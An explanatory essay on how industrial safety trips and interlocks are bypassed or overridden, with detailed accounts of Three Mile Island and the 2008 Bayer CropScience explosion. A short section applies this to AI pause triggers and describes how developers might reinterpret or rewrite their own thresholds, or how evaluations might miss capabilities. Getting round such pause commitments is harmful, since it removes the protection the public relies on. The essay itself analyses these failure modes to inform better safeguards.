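# Disabled and Bypassed Safety Trips at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Process Plants, and What They Imply for AI Pause Triggers

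## What a safety trip is and how it can be defeated

A safety trip is an automatic action that shuts down an industrial process, or starts an emergency system, when a measured quantity such as pressure or flow crosses a limit. Reactors, refineries and chemical works rely on trips because operators can misunderstand what is happening inside a plant or notice a problem too late. In several serious accidents, trips failed to protect the plant because people had disabled them beforehand or interrupted the automatic action before it finished. Crews did this at the nuclear power stations of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), and at process plants, sometimes just to get a unit running again. Some artificial intelligence companies have now committed in writing to stop training or releasing a model under stated conditions, and these commitments can fail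 in similar ways.

### The parts of a trip

In a refinery furnace, gas burners heat metal tubes from outside, and oil flowing through the tubes carries the heat away. If the oil stops while the burners keep firing, the tubes overheat and can burst. *Estimating Fired Heater Coils Safety Time using Transient Analysis* (Ahamad, Thakur and colleagues, 2017) gives two ordinary causes of lost flow, a pump stopping or someone closing an inlet valve by accident. The fuel must then be shut off within a limited time for the tubes to survive. The *Process Safety Beacon* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the usual protection, a device that cuts the burner gas when flow through the furnace drops too low.

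That device is a chain of sensor, setpoint, logic and actuator. The sensor measures the flow of oil. The setpoint is the value at which the trip acts, say 40 per cent of normal flow. The logic compares the reading with the setpoint and sends a yes-or-no signal. The actuator is the valve that closes the gas line.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises in its control systems guidance that a sensor should measure the thing that matters as directly as possible. For example, it should measure the flow of cooling water and not just whether the pump has stopped, since a pump can turn without moving any water. The setpoint has to leave room for the rest of the chain to work. Under the American nuclear regulator's definition of *Limiting safety system settings*, the setting must allow automatic action to correct the problem before the plant exceeds its safety limit. The logic often takes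 three sensors and acts when two of them agree, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. Actuators are often the least reliable part, according to HSE. A good one fails safe, meaning that if a valve loses its air or power, a spring moves it to the tripped position. The whole chain should also be independent of the ordinary control system, so that a single fault cannot both upset the process and disable the protection.

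Shutting a gas valve takes a single step, but emergency cooling needs pumps, power and water for as long as the danger lasts. IEC (2003), an edition of the process industry's main standard on protective systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission has since replaced, notes that some processes stay safe only while something continues to control them. A reactor core is one of these, because it gives off heat long after shutdown. When protection has to keep running for hours, people also have hours in which to interfere with it.

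An interlock blocks an action until a stated condition is met. On the furnace, an interlock keeps anyone from lighting the burners until a timed purge has swept leftover gas out of the firebox. Under HSE's definitions, a trip detects the onset of a hazard and acts to keep the plant in a safe state or return it to one, while an interlock prevents a step that might start the hazard. Everyday usage is looser. AIChE calls the furnace's low-flow trip an interlock, so you can't tell from the word alone which kind of device somebody bypassed.

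### Why trips are automatic, and why plants bypass them anyway

Speed is the obvious reason for leaving people out. In AFPM's *Question 33*, a discussion among refinery engineers published by an American fuel manufacturers' association, an engineer from Andeavor said his company's furnace trips wait one to four seconds before acting on low fuel-gas pressure and five to ten seconds before acting on low combustion air. An engineer from another refiner objected that nobody could react in four seconds. The reply was that nobody had to, because the delay only gives a blip in the instrument reading time to settle.

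People are also less reliable than good hardware, even when they have time. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action about once in every ten demands (events in which the protection is needed). Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce that to one in a hundred. An automatic trip also takes the decision away from people who may have a batch to finish or a schedule to keep. Engineering guidance gives this last advantage less attention than speed and reliability, but it is the most relevant to the accidents and to AI.

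Yet every plant needs some way to suspend its trips. A bypass is anything that stops a trip or interlock from acting while the process runs, whether as formal as a key switch or as crude as a wire or an air hose. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines it in its safety glossary as a device to inhibit a circuit or system "deliberately but temporarily". IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the current edition of the process standard, omits both adverbs and includes any action or facility that prevents all or part of the protection from working. The wider definition fits the accidents better, because many bypasses that are meant to be temporary are left in place.

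The IAEA glossary distinguishes two legitimate kinds of bypass. An operational bypass removes a protective action that is unnecessary in a particular operating mode or would make that mode unworkable. The standard example is start-up. When a crew lights the first burners of a cold furnace, the fuel-gas pressure may be outside the limits for normal running, and the high- and low-pressure trips may have to be bypassed briefly. A maintenance bypass allows testing and repair, so that a technician can calibrate a flow meter without shutting down the furnace it protects.

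Jeremy Theiss of Marathon Petroleum told the AFPM discussion that unnecessary trips during start-up and shutdown can also lead to unsafe conditions. His company handles part of the problem in the trip logic, so that nobody has to bypass the trip. While a furnace is starting up, it trips only if every burner loses its flame. Once more than half the burners are lit, the stricter rule returns and the furnace trips when fewer than half show a flame. Where a bypass is unavoidable, a plant should add a compensating measure, which is a temporary protection such as an extra operator who only watches the flow gauge. Permits and timers can limit who bypasses a trip and for how long.

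A bypass nearly always seems harmless. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2019) puts the typical design expectation for a safeguard at less than one real demand a year. Suppose the figure is one a year and demands arrive at random. A week-long bypass then has roughly one chance in fifty of coinciding with a demand, and the other forty-nine times the crew sees the bypass do no damage. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* warns of the false sense of security that follows. The one-in-fifty estimate is probably too low, because demands do not arrive at random. People most want to bypass a trip during start-ups and process upsets, which is also when a process is most likely to leave its limits.

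### Five ways to lose the protection

The most familiar way to defeat a trip is to bypass it. A technician clips a wire across the contacts of the furnace's low-flow relay, and the burners keep firing no matter what the flow meter reads.

Someone can also defeat a trip by moving its setpoint, so that it still works but acts too late or never. An engineer tired of false trips might lower the furnace's limit from 40 per cent of normal flow to 10. Lengthening the time delay has much the same effect, which is why Richard Todd, a consultant in the AFPM discussion, wanted engineers to check every delay against the time from the start of an upset to an unsafe state. A moved setpoint is harder to spot than a bypass wire because a quick test will still show the valve closing.

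An override here means stopping or cutting back a protective action after it has begun. Many engineers use the word more broadly. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* lists it beside "defeat" and "inhibit" as another name for a bypass. The narrower meaning is the most useful for studying accidents because it distinguishes two states of mind. A person who bypasses a trip expects not to need it, whereas a person who overrides one has watched it act and concluded that the action was a mistake or has done enough. For example, an operator might reopen the gas valve a minute after the trip closed it because he believes, in good faith but wrongly, that the flow meter is faulty.

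A written shutdown limit is one at which the rules require people to shut down, with no automatic trip. For example, a furnace manual may require a shutdown above a certain tube temperature, but the crew may carry on when the gauge passes that figure during a busy shift. The operator has to do the work of both the logic and the actuator. IEC therefore required designers who rely on a human action to specify its reliability and include that figure in their calculations. When a limit exists only on paper, people can also argue about whether its author had the present circumstances in mind.

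Finally, a trip can fail without anyone knowing. For example, sludge can block the thin pipe that connects the flow meter to the furnace tube, leaving the reading stuck at a normal value for months. The IAEA calls this a latent weakness, an undetected degradation in part of a safety layer. Normal operation doesn't reveal it, because a working trip and a failed one look the same until the process needs them. The remedy is a proof test, which checks that the whole chain still works, from sensor to valve. HSE's rule of thumb amounts to testing about ten times as often as the trip is expected to fail or be needed.

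These routes sometimes overlap. A bypass that a technician forgets to remove becomes a dead trip when the next shift takes over. A broken sensor that everybody knows about but nobody repairs because the plant is busy is closer to a bypass than to a hidden fault. The distinction depends on how much somebody knew and how deliberately they acted, which tends to be the hardest thing for an inquiry to establish.

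### AI pause triggers

An AI pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which an AI developer is supposed to stop training or deployment. The condition may be a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a pause. Under such a policy, for example, the company might have to stop training if a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and resume only when it has safeguards adequate for that capability.

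Such a trigger resembles a trip, with tests of the model in place of the sensor and a threshold in place of the setpoint. But people serve as the logic and the actuator. Staff have to judge whether the test results meet the condition, and nothing happens until executives order the pause. A furnace valve closes regardless of what the shutdown costs the refinery, whereas executives may hold off because of revenue, investors, a launch date or a rival's progress.

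That puts most pause triggers nearer to a written shutdown limit than to a trip. The one-in-ten failure rate doesn't carry over to them, because it describes trained operators responding to a clear alarm in a well-designed control room, with nothing to gain by ignoring it. The argument from speed also applies less well. Furnace tubes can fail before people have time to meet, whereas training a large model takes weeks or months and usually leaves time to deliberate. The case for taking the decision away from people with a stake in it therefore rests mostly on their motives. They can use the time to reinterpret or rewrite the condition, and a developer that wrote its own threshold can change it without touching any hardware.

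The threshold for an AI pause is also harder to define. Flow through a tube has a unit, and metallurgists can work out what temperature the steel will stand, but an AI system's abilities have no comparable scale. A test that misses an ability the system has is equivalent to a blocked flow meter.

Much the same questions are useful for an accident and for an AI pause: what was defeated and by which route, whether an operator, a manager or the designer did it, whether that person had permission, whether the rules allowed anyone to give that permission, why it was done, and whether the missing protection would have changed the outcome. The last question is the easiest to overlook in an account of an accident, but a bypass discovered afterward was not necessarily the cause. For example, if a furnace tube bursts from corrosion while oil is flowing normally, a wire across the low-flow relay is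 a serious breach of the rules but has nothing to do with the fire.

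## Three Mile Island: emergency cooling cut back on a misread level

On the morning of 28 March 1979, the automatic protections at Three Mile Island worked. The reactor tripped within seconds of losing part of its cooling, and two minutes later emergency pumps began forcing water into it. The operators then cut the flow by more than 90% because they believed, from a gauge reading, that the reactor had too much water. It was actually losing water through a stuck valve, and over the next few hours the upper part of the core overheated and fell apart.

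The gauge was working properly, but the crew misunderstood what it showed. They cut back the emergency cooling because they thought too much water might damage the plant, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission.

### The pressurizer, the relief valve and high-pressure injection

The reactor in Unit 2 heated water that circulated in a closed loop through two steam generators. There, the hot loop water boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the resulting steam drove the turbine. The loop water had to stay liquid, because steam cools fuel less well. Water under pressure boils at a higher temperature, so the plant kept the loop at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

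A tank called the pressurizer held the loop at that pressure. It normally contained 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. Operators raised or lowered the pressure by heating or cooling the water in the tank. When the loop water warmed and expanded, some of it moved into the tank and compressed the steam, which acted as a cushion. The rest of the loop was supposed to contain only liquid. As long as it did, the level in the pressurizer was a fair guide to whether the whole system had enough water.

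The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer. It opened when the pressure rose too high, let steam escape through a drain pipe into a tank on the floor of the containment building, and closed once the pressure had fallen. If it failed to close, operators could shut a second valve in the same line, the block valve.

The emergency high-pressure injection pumps were the defence against a leak. They started automatically when the loop pressure dropped too far, and delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A reactor needs this water even after a trip, because the fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6 per cent as much as the chain reaction did.

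### The accident minute by minute

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with Unit 2 at 97 per cent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The Kemeny Commission thought a faulty valve had probably caused this by letting water into the compressed-air lines of the water-purifying equipment. The same thing had happened at least twice before, and the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, had not fixed the problem.

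The turbine shut down automatically two seconds later. The steam generators were no longer removing heat properly, so the loop water warmed and expanded. The pressure rose by 100 psi, and the relief valve opened as designed. Pressure kept climbing, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor tripped and the control rods dropped into the core.

The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes.

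About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started high-pressure injection. About two and a half minutes after that, Edward Frederick, one of the two operators in the control room, shut down one of the pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Within another minute or so, the water in the loop reached its boiling point and steam bubbles began to form. The operators still thought they had too much water and began draining some through another pipe.

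The steam generators also had no emergency water for the first eight minutes, because a valve on each of the two supply lines had been closed before the accident. The emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, but the closed valves kept the water out. Workers had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test, and the Commission could not tell whether nobody had reopened them or somebody had closed them again by mistake. Lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and nobody noticed the other. Craig Faust, the second operator, found the problem and opened the valves.

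The decision to cut back injection had the greatest effect on the outcome. Two closed safety valves also left the plant without emergency feedwater for eight minutes, but the Commission concluded that this had no significant effect on the outcome, apart from adding to the confusion.

Shortly after 5:00 a.m. the four large pumps that circulated the loop water began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared damage to the pumps and piping, so they switched off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which stopped the forced flow through the core. By about 6:00 at least a few of the metal tubes that held the fuel had burst, and by 6:15 the water had fallen below the top of the core.

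Someone finally closed the block valve at 6:22. Leland Rogers, the site representative for the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), recalled asking about the valve in a conference call shortly after 6:00. Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water, and the crew did not restore full injection for almost an hour. The Commission could not explain the delay. At 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. The operators turned the injection pumps back up at about 7:20, but only for 18 minutes.

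Before anyone could look inside the reactor vessel, the Kemeny Commission estimated that the tubes had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods and that several feet of the upper core had collapsed. Nearly all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel stayed inside the plant, and the Commission expected a negligible effect on physical health. It put the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion, even if the owners could repair the reactor.

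The Commission also found that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the relief valve stuck open. A rough calculation supports this. The system lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, including the water the operators drained off, for an average of 320 gallons a minute. Full injection supplied about three times that much, and the reduced flow supplied less than a third of it. The leak would have been faster if injection had kept the pressure up, but the margin is wide. Even people who defend the operators accept the Commission's finding.

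### Why the level rose as the reactor emptied

The pressurizer level rose for several reasons. At first the operators were adding water with an ordinary pump, as they usually did after a trip, because water shrinks as it cools. By 48 seconds they were adding more than the relief valve was letting out. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the loop water heated up again and expanded into the pressurizer.

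After about five minutes, boiling became the main cause of the rising water level in the pressurizer. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so bubbles forming around the core pushed liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. Similarly, when you open a warm bottle of soda, bubbles push the liquid up the neck, and the bottle looks fuller at the top even as the drink spills out. The gauge correctly showed the level rising in the pressurizer, but that level no longer indicated how much water was around the fuel.

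The operators also believed that the relief valve had closed, because a light on the panel had changed. The light showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had gone off. HSE's advice on direct measurement is meant to prevent this fault. A sensor on the valve, or a flow meter in the pipe behind it, would have shown that the valve was still open.

Other instrument readings conflicted with the crew's view. After injection began, the loop pressure kept falling while the temperature levelled off. The Kemeny Commission thought the operators should have recognized from this combination that the system had a leak and needed full injection. The control room displayed both figures, but no instrument combined them to show that the water had reached its boiling point.

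More evidence came from the containment building. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit that collects leakage. At 4:15 the safety disc burst on the tank that received steam from the relief valve. Temperature and pressure in the building rose, and the crew turned on fans and cooling equipment without working out where the heat came from. At 4:20 the instruments that count neutrons in the core read higher than normal, which was another sign of steam around the fuel, and the circulation pumps then began to shake.

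The temperature of the drain pipe behind the relief valve should have been the easiest clue that the valve was open, because escaping steam would heat the pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and recorded data show that the pipe reached 285°F. But the relief valve or one of its neighbours had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was usually hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some just over 200°F. He recalled a reading near 230°F on the morning of the accident, which he attributed to heat left from the valve's brief, normal opening.

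A second procedure required operators to close the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F, but the plant had evidently been running above that limit. If crews had followed the procedure, the block valve would presumably have been shut before the accident began, and a stuck relief valve could not have drained the reactor. Instead, they had become used to the pipe being hot, so its temperature didn't alarm them on 28 March.

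The design of the control room made all this harder. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators couldn't silence the trivial ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust told the Kemeny Commission. The Commission also found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel and that the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind. An operator had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company changed nothing.

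### The fear of a full system

Reactor operators called a system "solid" when water filled it completely, including the pressurizer. Water barely compresses, so without a cushion of steam the pressure is difficult to control. A little extra water or heat can raise it sharply and may damage pipes or valves. Instructors had taught the crew never to let the system go solid. Frederick told the Kemeny Commission that the fast-rising level had made him think too much water was being injected and the system would soon be solid.

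The fear was reasonable, but the training gave it too much weight. Mike Derivan was a shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a B&W reactor. He recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that B&W would fail a candidate in its certification exam for breaking its rules on injection. Those rules suited a leak from the water-filled parts of the loop. In such a leak, pressure and level fall together, so a recovering level is good evidence that injection has worked. But when the leak is from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, the level rises as the pressure falls. Derivan says B&W did not train operators for that case because the company did not understand it.

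Crews could not practise for the conditions of 28 March on the simulator, because B&W had not programmed it to reproduce them. B&W's instructors also did not know exactly which procedures the plant was using. Better students would not have solved the problem. The Kemeny Commission noted that the plant's candidates scored above the national average in the licensing exams of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, and the training programme met the NRC's standard.

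The written procedures gave operators little help in deciding when they could safely stop injection. The Kemeny Commission called the ones that applied to this accident "at least very confusing" and thought operators could read them as instructions to do what they did. The procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, added that the procedures gave operators no step-by-step method for diagnosing the problem from their instruments. He considered this a significant cause of the accident because the industry expected crews to follow written procedures closely.

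The regulator had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which engineers had studied for years and which drains a reactor so fast that only automatic equipment can respond. Small leaks were more likely, and they leave people time to act and therefore to make mistakes. According to the Kemeny Commission, a 1974 government risk study had implied that the industry should expect an accident like this one within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run. The NRC made no systematic use of the study when it reviewed designs.

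Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the Kemeny Commission that the prevailing "mindset" had treated the operator as a force for good. Analysts who left operators out of their calculations thought this was cautious, because they assumed operators could only help. Pigford thought the industry had paid too little attention to operators' ability to defeat the safety system. The plant was designed to start injection automatically, but far less thought had gone into what would make a competent operator stop it.

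### Davis-Besse and the warnings that went nowhere

Another crew had already made the same mistake at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident in Pennsylvania. The plant lost feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open. According to the approximate timeline in Devanney's *A Little Background*, the operators tripped the reactor about two minutes into the event, and injection started about a minute later. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the crew stopped the injection pumps.

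The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, and the crew shut the block valve about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck. The core was not damaged. In an internal memorandum quoted by the Kemeny Commission, a B&W engineer later wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that water would no longer have covered the core.

Derivan, the supervisor on that shift, writes that all five licensed operators involved either helped decide to stop injection or went along with it. Even after they worked out why the level gauge had gone off scale, they were reluctant to restart the pumps, purely because of the indicated level and their training. The NRC's regional office disliked the plant's report on the event because it did not call the decision an error. The man who wrote most of the report had been in the control room and thought the decision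 was correct.

Several people then noticed the danger. On 1 November 1977, a B&W engineer named Kelly pointed out in a memorandum that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection when the level recovered, without regard to pressure. He suggested guidelines for operators, but he phrased his note as a request for colleagues' thoughts. A colleague named Walters replied nine days later that the operators had responded correctly given their training. In Derivan's reading of the reply, both Walters and B&W's training department still assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak. That assumption had caused the trouble at Davis-Besse.

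Later warnings were more direct. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior B&W engineer urged the company in the strongest terms to give operators clear instructions, because the same mistake in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to respond wrongly to this kind of event. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. His analysis reached B&W, the NRC and the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety.

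The Kemeny Commission found that none of these organisations told the utilities. Derivan, watching the news in Ohio in March 1979, couldn't understand why the crew in Pennsylvania hadn't known what happened at his plant. The Commission blamed a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions and sometimes studied them at length, but nobody was responsible for getting the answers to the control room.

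### Operator error or faulty training

Other investigators had already named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it thought operator error explained too little. It listed deficient training, unclear procedures, unheeded warnings and a badly designed control room, and concluded that, given these faults, an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". In a separate statement, Pigford held the utility mainly responsible, but assigned a large share of the responsibility to the equipment suppliers and the engineers who had designed the plant.

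Derivan objects that this still leaves the crew with the blame. About a dozen operators at two plants, eighteen months apart, made the same choice for the same reason, and he finds it implausible that so many people were independently careless. He compares them to a driver whose simulator rewards the wrong way of steering out of a skid, who then does as he was taught on real ice and is faulted in the accident report. Derivan thinks the root cause was B&W's simulator training together with inadequate procedures, and a contributing cause was that B&W itself did not understand how the plant would respond to such a leak. He complains that neither the Kemeny Commission nor a second inquiry, which the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC, was willing to say so. By his account, both discussed the faults in the simulator training but hedged on who had made the error.

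Derivan also suggests that the investigators understood the root cause and left it out, partly because the plant's owner was likely to sue B&W and partly because they did not want to cast doubt on every other reactor in operation. He presents this as speculation and offers no document to support it. The Kemeny Commission's report is evidence against it. The Commission was less direct than Derivan would like, but it did state that the lack of understanding behind the operators' mistake existed within the NRC, the utility and its suppliers.

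Derivan has an interest in the question too, since he supervised a crew that did the same thing. But his main claim doesn't depend on his word. The Kemeny Commission confirmed that the Davis-Besse operators interfered with injection, apparently because of the rising level. If Derivan reports Walters's reply fairly, the supplier approved that response in writing. I expect most crews with this training would have cut the flow at Three Mile Island as well.

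The defence is weaker for the two hours that followed. Training explains why Frederick cut the flow, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody reconsidered the decision as the pressure stayed low, the sump filled and the pumps began to shake. The Davis-Besse crew had the same training and found their open valve in about 20 minutes. Their task was easier, though, because their reactor had been at low power, while the Three Mile Island crew had gone eight minutes without emergency feedwater and had got used to a hot drain pipe. Derivan himself accepts that the operators made mistakes, but says they made them after their training had led them into conditions that nobody had analysed correctly.

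### New rules for stopping injection

Eight days after the accident, the NRC replaced the operators' informal test for cutting back injection, a recovering level, with a written one. In *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), it told owners of B&W reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. If low pressure had started high-pressure injection, operators had to leave it running until the plant met stated conditions. The NRC issued a parallel rule in *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) on 14 April and revised the instructions for B&W plants in *IE Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) on 21 April.

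The April rules let operators stop high-pressure injection in two cases. The first was a large leak, in which the pressure falls so far that a separate pair of low-pressure pumps can take over. Each of those pumps had to be delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had to have been stable for 20 minutes. In the second case, the loop was still under pressure. Injection had to have run for 20 minutes, and the water throughout the loop had to be at least 50°F below its boiling point at the existing pressure. If operators stopped injection and could not maintain that margin, the NRC required them to restart it.

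This rule would have barred Frederick from cutting the flow when he did, because injection had been running for about two and a half minutes and the water was about a minute from boiling. Neither of the rule's conditions depends on the pressurizer level, so a high reading would not have justified cutting it.

The NRC still allowed operators to stop a safety system if leaving it on would make the plant unsafe, such as by threatening the reactor vessel. Cold water entering a hot steel vessel under high pressure can crack it, so the fear of too much injection had some basis. The new rule allowed for that danger but set out what operators had to establish before stopping a system.

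In April the NRC also required plants to keep some of the large circulation pumps running during injection, an understandable response to a crew that had switched off all four. Less than four months later, on 26 July, the NRC announced in *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979) that new information required it to modify its earlier instructions, including the one about the pumps. It had based the pump requirement on a single accident, and a rule made that way can fit the accident too closely.

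The NRC's later action plan required a control-room display of the margin to boiling, so that operators no longer had to work it out from separate gauges. It also required a reliable indication of whether the relief valve was open, based on the valve's position or the flow in its discharge pipe. Each shift had to have a technical adviser educated in engineering or science and trained in how the plant behaves during accidents.

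The accident gives some reason to doubt how much an adviser could have done alone. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m. He recognised that something very unusual was happening, and he told the Kemeny Commission that he had never seen the pressurizer level go so high while the pressure was low. But the block valve stayed open for more than an hour and a half after he arrived. An adviser who had learned that level and pressure move together would probably have been just as puzzled, unless he had a display showing that the water was boiling.

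## Bayer CropScience, 2008: interlocks bypassed to restart a pesticide unit

At the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, some operators routinely bypassed an interlock during startup because a weak heater could not reach the temperature the interlock required. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had cut back emergency cooling during an accident they did not understand. On 28 August 2008, with the Bayer interlock bypassed, the crew fed reactive waste into a vessel that was cold and almost empty. The vessel exploded that night, killing two workers and injuring eight other people.

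The fullest account is *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board blamed the bypass, but it also found so many other problems with the start-up that people have drawn quite different lessons from the report.

### Why the solvent had to be hot

The plant made methomyl, an insecticide that Bayer also used to make another product, Larvin. The reaction produced methomyl dissolved in a solvent. Operators added a second solvent to crystallize it, separated the crystals in centrifuges, and distilled the leftover liquid to recover the solvents. This left a flammable residue that was typically about 22 per cent methomyl. Bayer burned the residue as boiler fuel, but first had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5 per cent.

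The unit broke down leftover methomyl in the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel. Methomyl decomposes when heated, releasing heat and gas. The reaction needs no other chemical, and it goes faster at higher temperatures and concentrations. The procedure therefore required operators to fill about 30 per cent of the treater with clean solvent and pump it through a heater until it reached about 135°C before opening the valve that let the residue in.

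The hot solvent diluted the residue and absorbed heat from the reaction. It also made the methomyl break down almost as soon as it arrived, so little built up. In a cold vessel, methomyl would collect unreacted, and when the liquid later warmed, all of it would start to break down together. Similarly, a lit gas burner consumes gas as it comes out, but if the gas runs unlit for ten minutes before someone strikes a match, it all burns at once.

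The written procedure warned that heating the vessel with more than 1.3 per cent methomyl in it could cause a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction then gives off more heat. The vessel's relief system, which let out excess pressure, was designed for at most 280 pounds of methomyl. The original design study had concluded that no relief system could protect the vessel if the concentration went above the design limit, so safety depended on keeping the residue out until the solvent was hot.

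### Three interlocks and an open password

Three interlocks held the feed valve shut until the treater was ready. One required a minimum temperature, which prevented operators from feeding residue into cold liquid. Another kept the valve closed if the pressure was too high. The third required the circulation pump to be moving liquid, so that the residue would mix with the hot solvent.

At least two of the three interlocks were bypassed on 28 August. The control-room operators had bypassed the temperature interlock. A contractor had bypassed the flow interlock while installing a new control system that summer, and nobody had restored it. Some operators also bypassed the pressure interlock during start-ups. Doing so that night would probably have made little difference, because the pressure stayed steady until the last few minutes.

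Control-room operators did not have the password needed to bypass the temperature and pressure interlocks. But supervisors at the Institute plant commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could get past safety systems they found troublesome. In August 2008 a supervisor had left a login open, and anyone at the console could change the settings.

### A heater that fell five degrees short

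The plant's designers originally specified a minimum of 85°C for the treater, but early runs at that temperature did not break down enough methomyl. Further studies gave 135°C as the right temperature, and engineers added a heater to reach it. More than one operator told the Chemical Safety Board that the heater could heat the solvent only to about 130°C.

The interlock still kept the feed valve shut at 130°C, so some operators bypassed it. They opened the valve by hand when the solvent was within five or ten degrees of the required temperature and let the heat from the reaction warm it the rest of the way. In those start-ups the treater already contained plenty of hot solvent, and the reaction did not release enough energy to cause an explosion.

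The operators needed only a few degrees of leeway, but the bypass removed the temperature limit altogether, so they could open the valve at 60°C as well as at 130°C. Bayer could have repaired or replaced the heater instead. If its engineers had found 125°C safe, it could also have lowered the setpoint to that temperature, and the interlock would still have blocked feed into a cold vessel.

Bayer already had reason to review how crews bypassed interlocks. In August 1993, under a previous owner, an explosion in the same unit killed one worker. Investigators recommended that the procedures for bypassing interlocks be revised to cover temporary bypasses, such as those during start-up. In 2005 a Bayer team studied the unit's hazards and noted that operators could change programs and alarm settings without authorization, but recommended nothing to stop them. Because the team assumed that the interlocks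 would always be active and that crews would follow the procedure, it decided that the treater needed no further protection against a runaway reaction.

The Board gave conflicting accounts of how much managers knew. In April 2009 its chairman, John Bresland, told a congressional subcommittee that the practice was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2009). The final report instead said managers were so far removed from the unit that they were unaware of the practice. Yet in the accompanying press release, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2011), the Board's investigations manager, John Vorderbrueggen, said operators had bypassed the interlock before with managers' knowledge. The open logins make it hard to believe that nobody above the operators knew, but they don't show how far up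 the knowledge went.

### The start-up of August 2008

Bayer ran the methomyl unit for only a few months at a time and did major work between runs. In the summer of 2008, it replaced the corroded 25-year-old treater with a new one of the same design and installed a new Siemens computer control system. The crew planned to start the first part of the process on Monday 25 August.

When the start-up began, a solvent line was missing a valve, another valve was broken, and only one of the two centrifuges worked. These faults and the poorly adjusted controls upset the balance between the two solvents, so the methomyl stayed dissolved. When operators opened the centrifuge, they found no crystals.

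The operators wrongly concluded that the reactor wasn't making any methomyl. Samples of the liquid going to distillation contained as much as 4 per cent methomyl, eight times the limit, but the staff did not review the laboratory results. The centrifuge also kept stopping because the dissolved methomyl had made the liquid level in it too high. The operators did not recognize the cause, so they bypassed the high-level trip and ran the centrifuge by hand.

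At about 4:00 a.m. on Thursday 28 August, a control-room operator opened the feed valve to the treater. Nobody had added the solvent or heated it. The residue flowed in at about 1.5 gallons a minute and contained up to 40 per cent methomyl, almost twice the usual amount.

At the 6:00 a.m. shift change, the night crew did not tell the day crew that it had started filling the treater. A day-shift field operator believed the treater was still out of service and so did not take the sample that the procedure required. By early evening the treater held about 1,300 gallons at 60 to 65°C.

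At 6:14 p.m. a field operator started the circulation pump. The crew added solvent at about 80°C, which warmed the methomyl that had been collecting all day. The residue also contained an unreacted ingredient that breaks down at a lower temperature than methomyl. Bayer had not taught the operators that this ingredient could also lead to a runaway reaction.

The temperature began to climb at 6:38. The control-room operator had switched on the automatic heating and thought it was working normally. But a closed valve was keeping steam out of the heater, and the heat was coming from the reaction.

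By about 10:24 p.m. the liquid had reached 141°C and was warming by more than two degrees a minute. A pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common problem on the old treater, and sent two field operators to check it. He also switched the circulation to full cooling, but the cooler could not have removed enough heat to stop the reaction. An error in the new control system had shut off the circulation a few minutes earlier, but the Board concluded that this did not cause the explosion.

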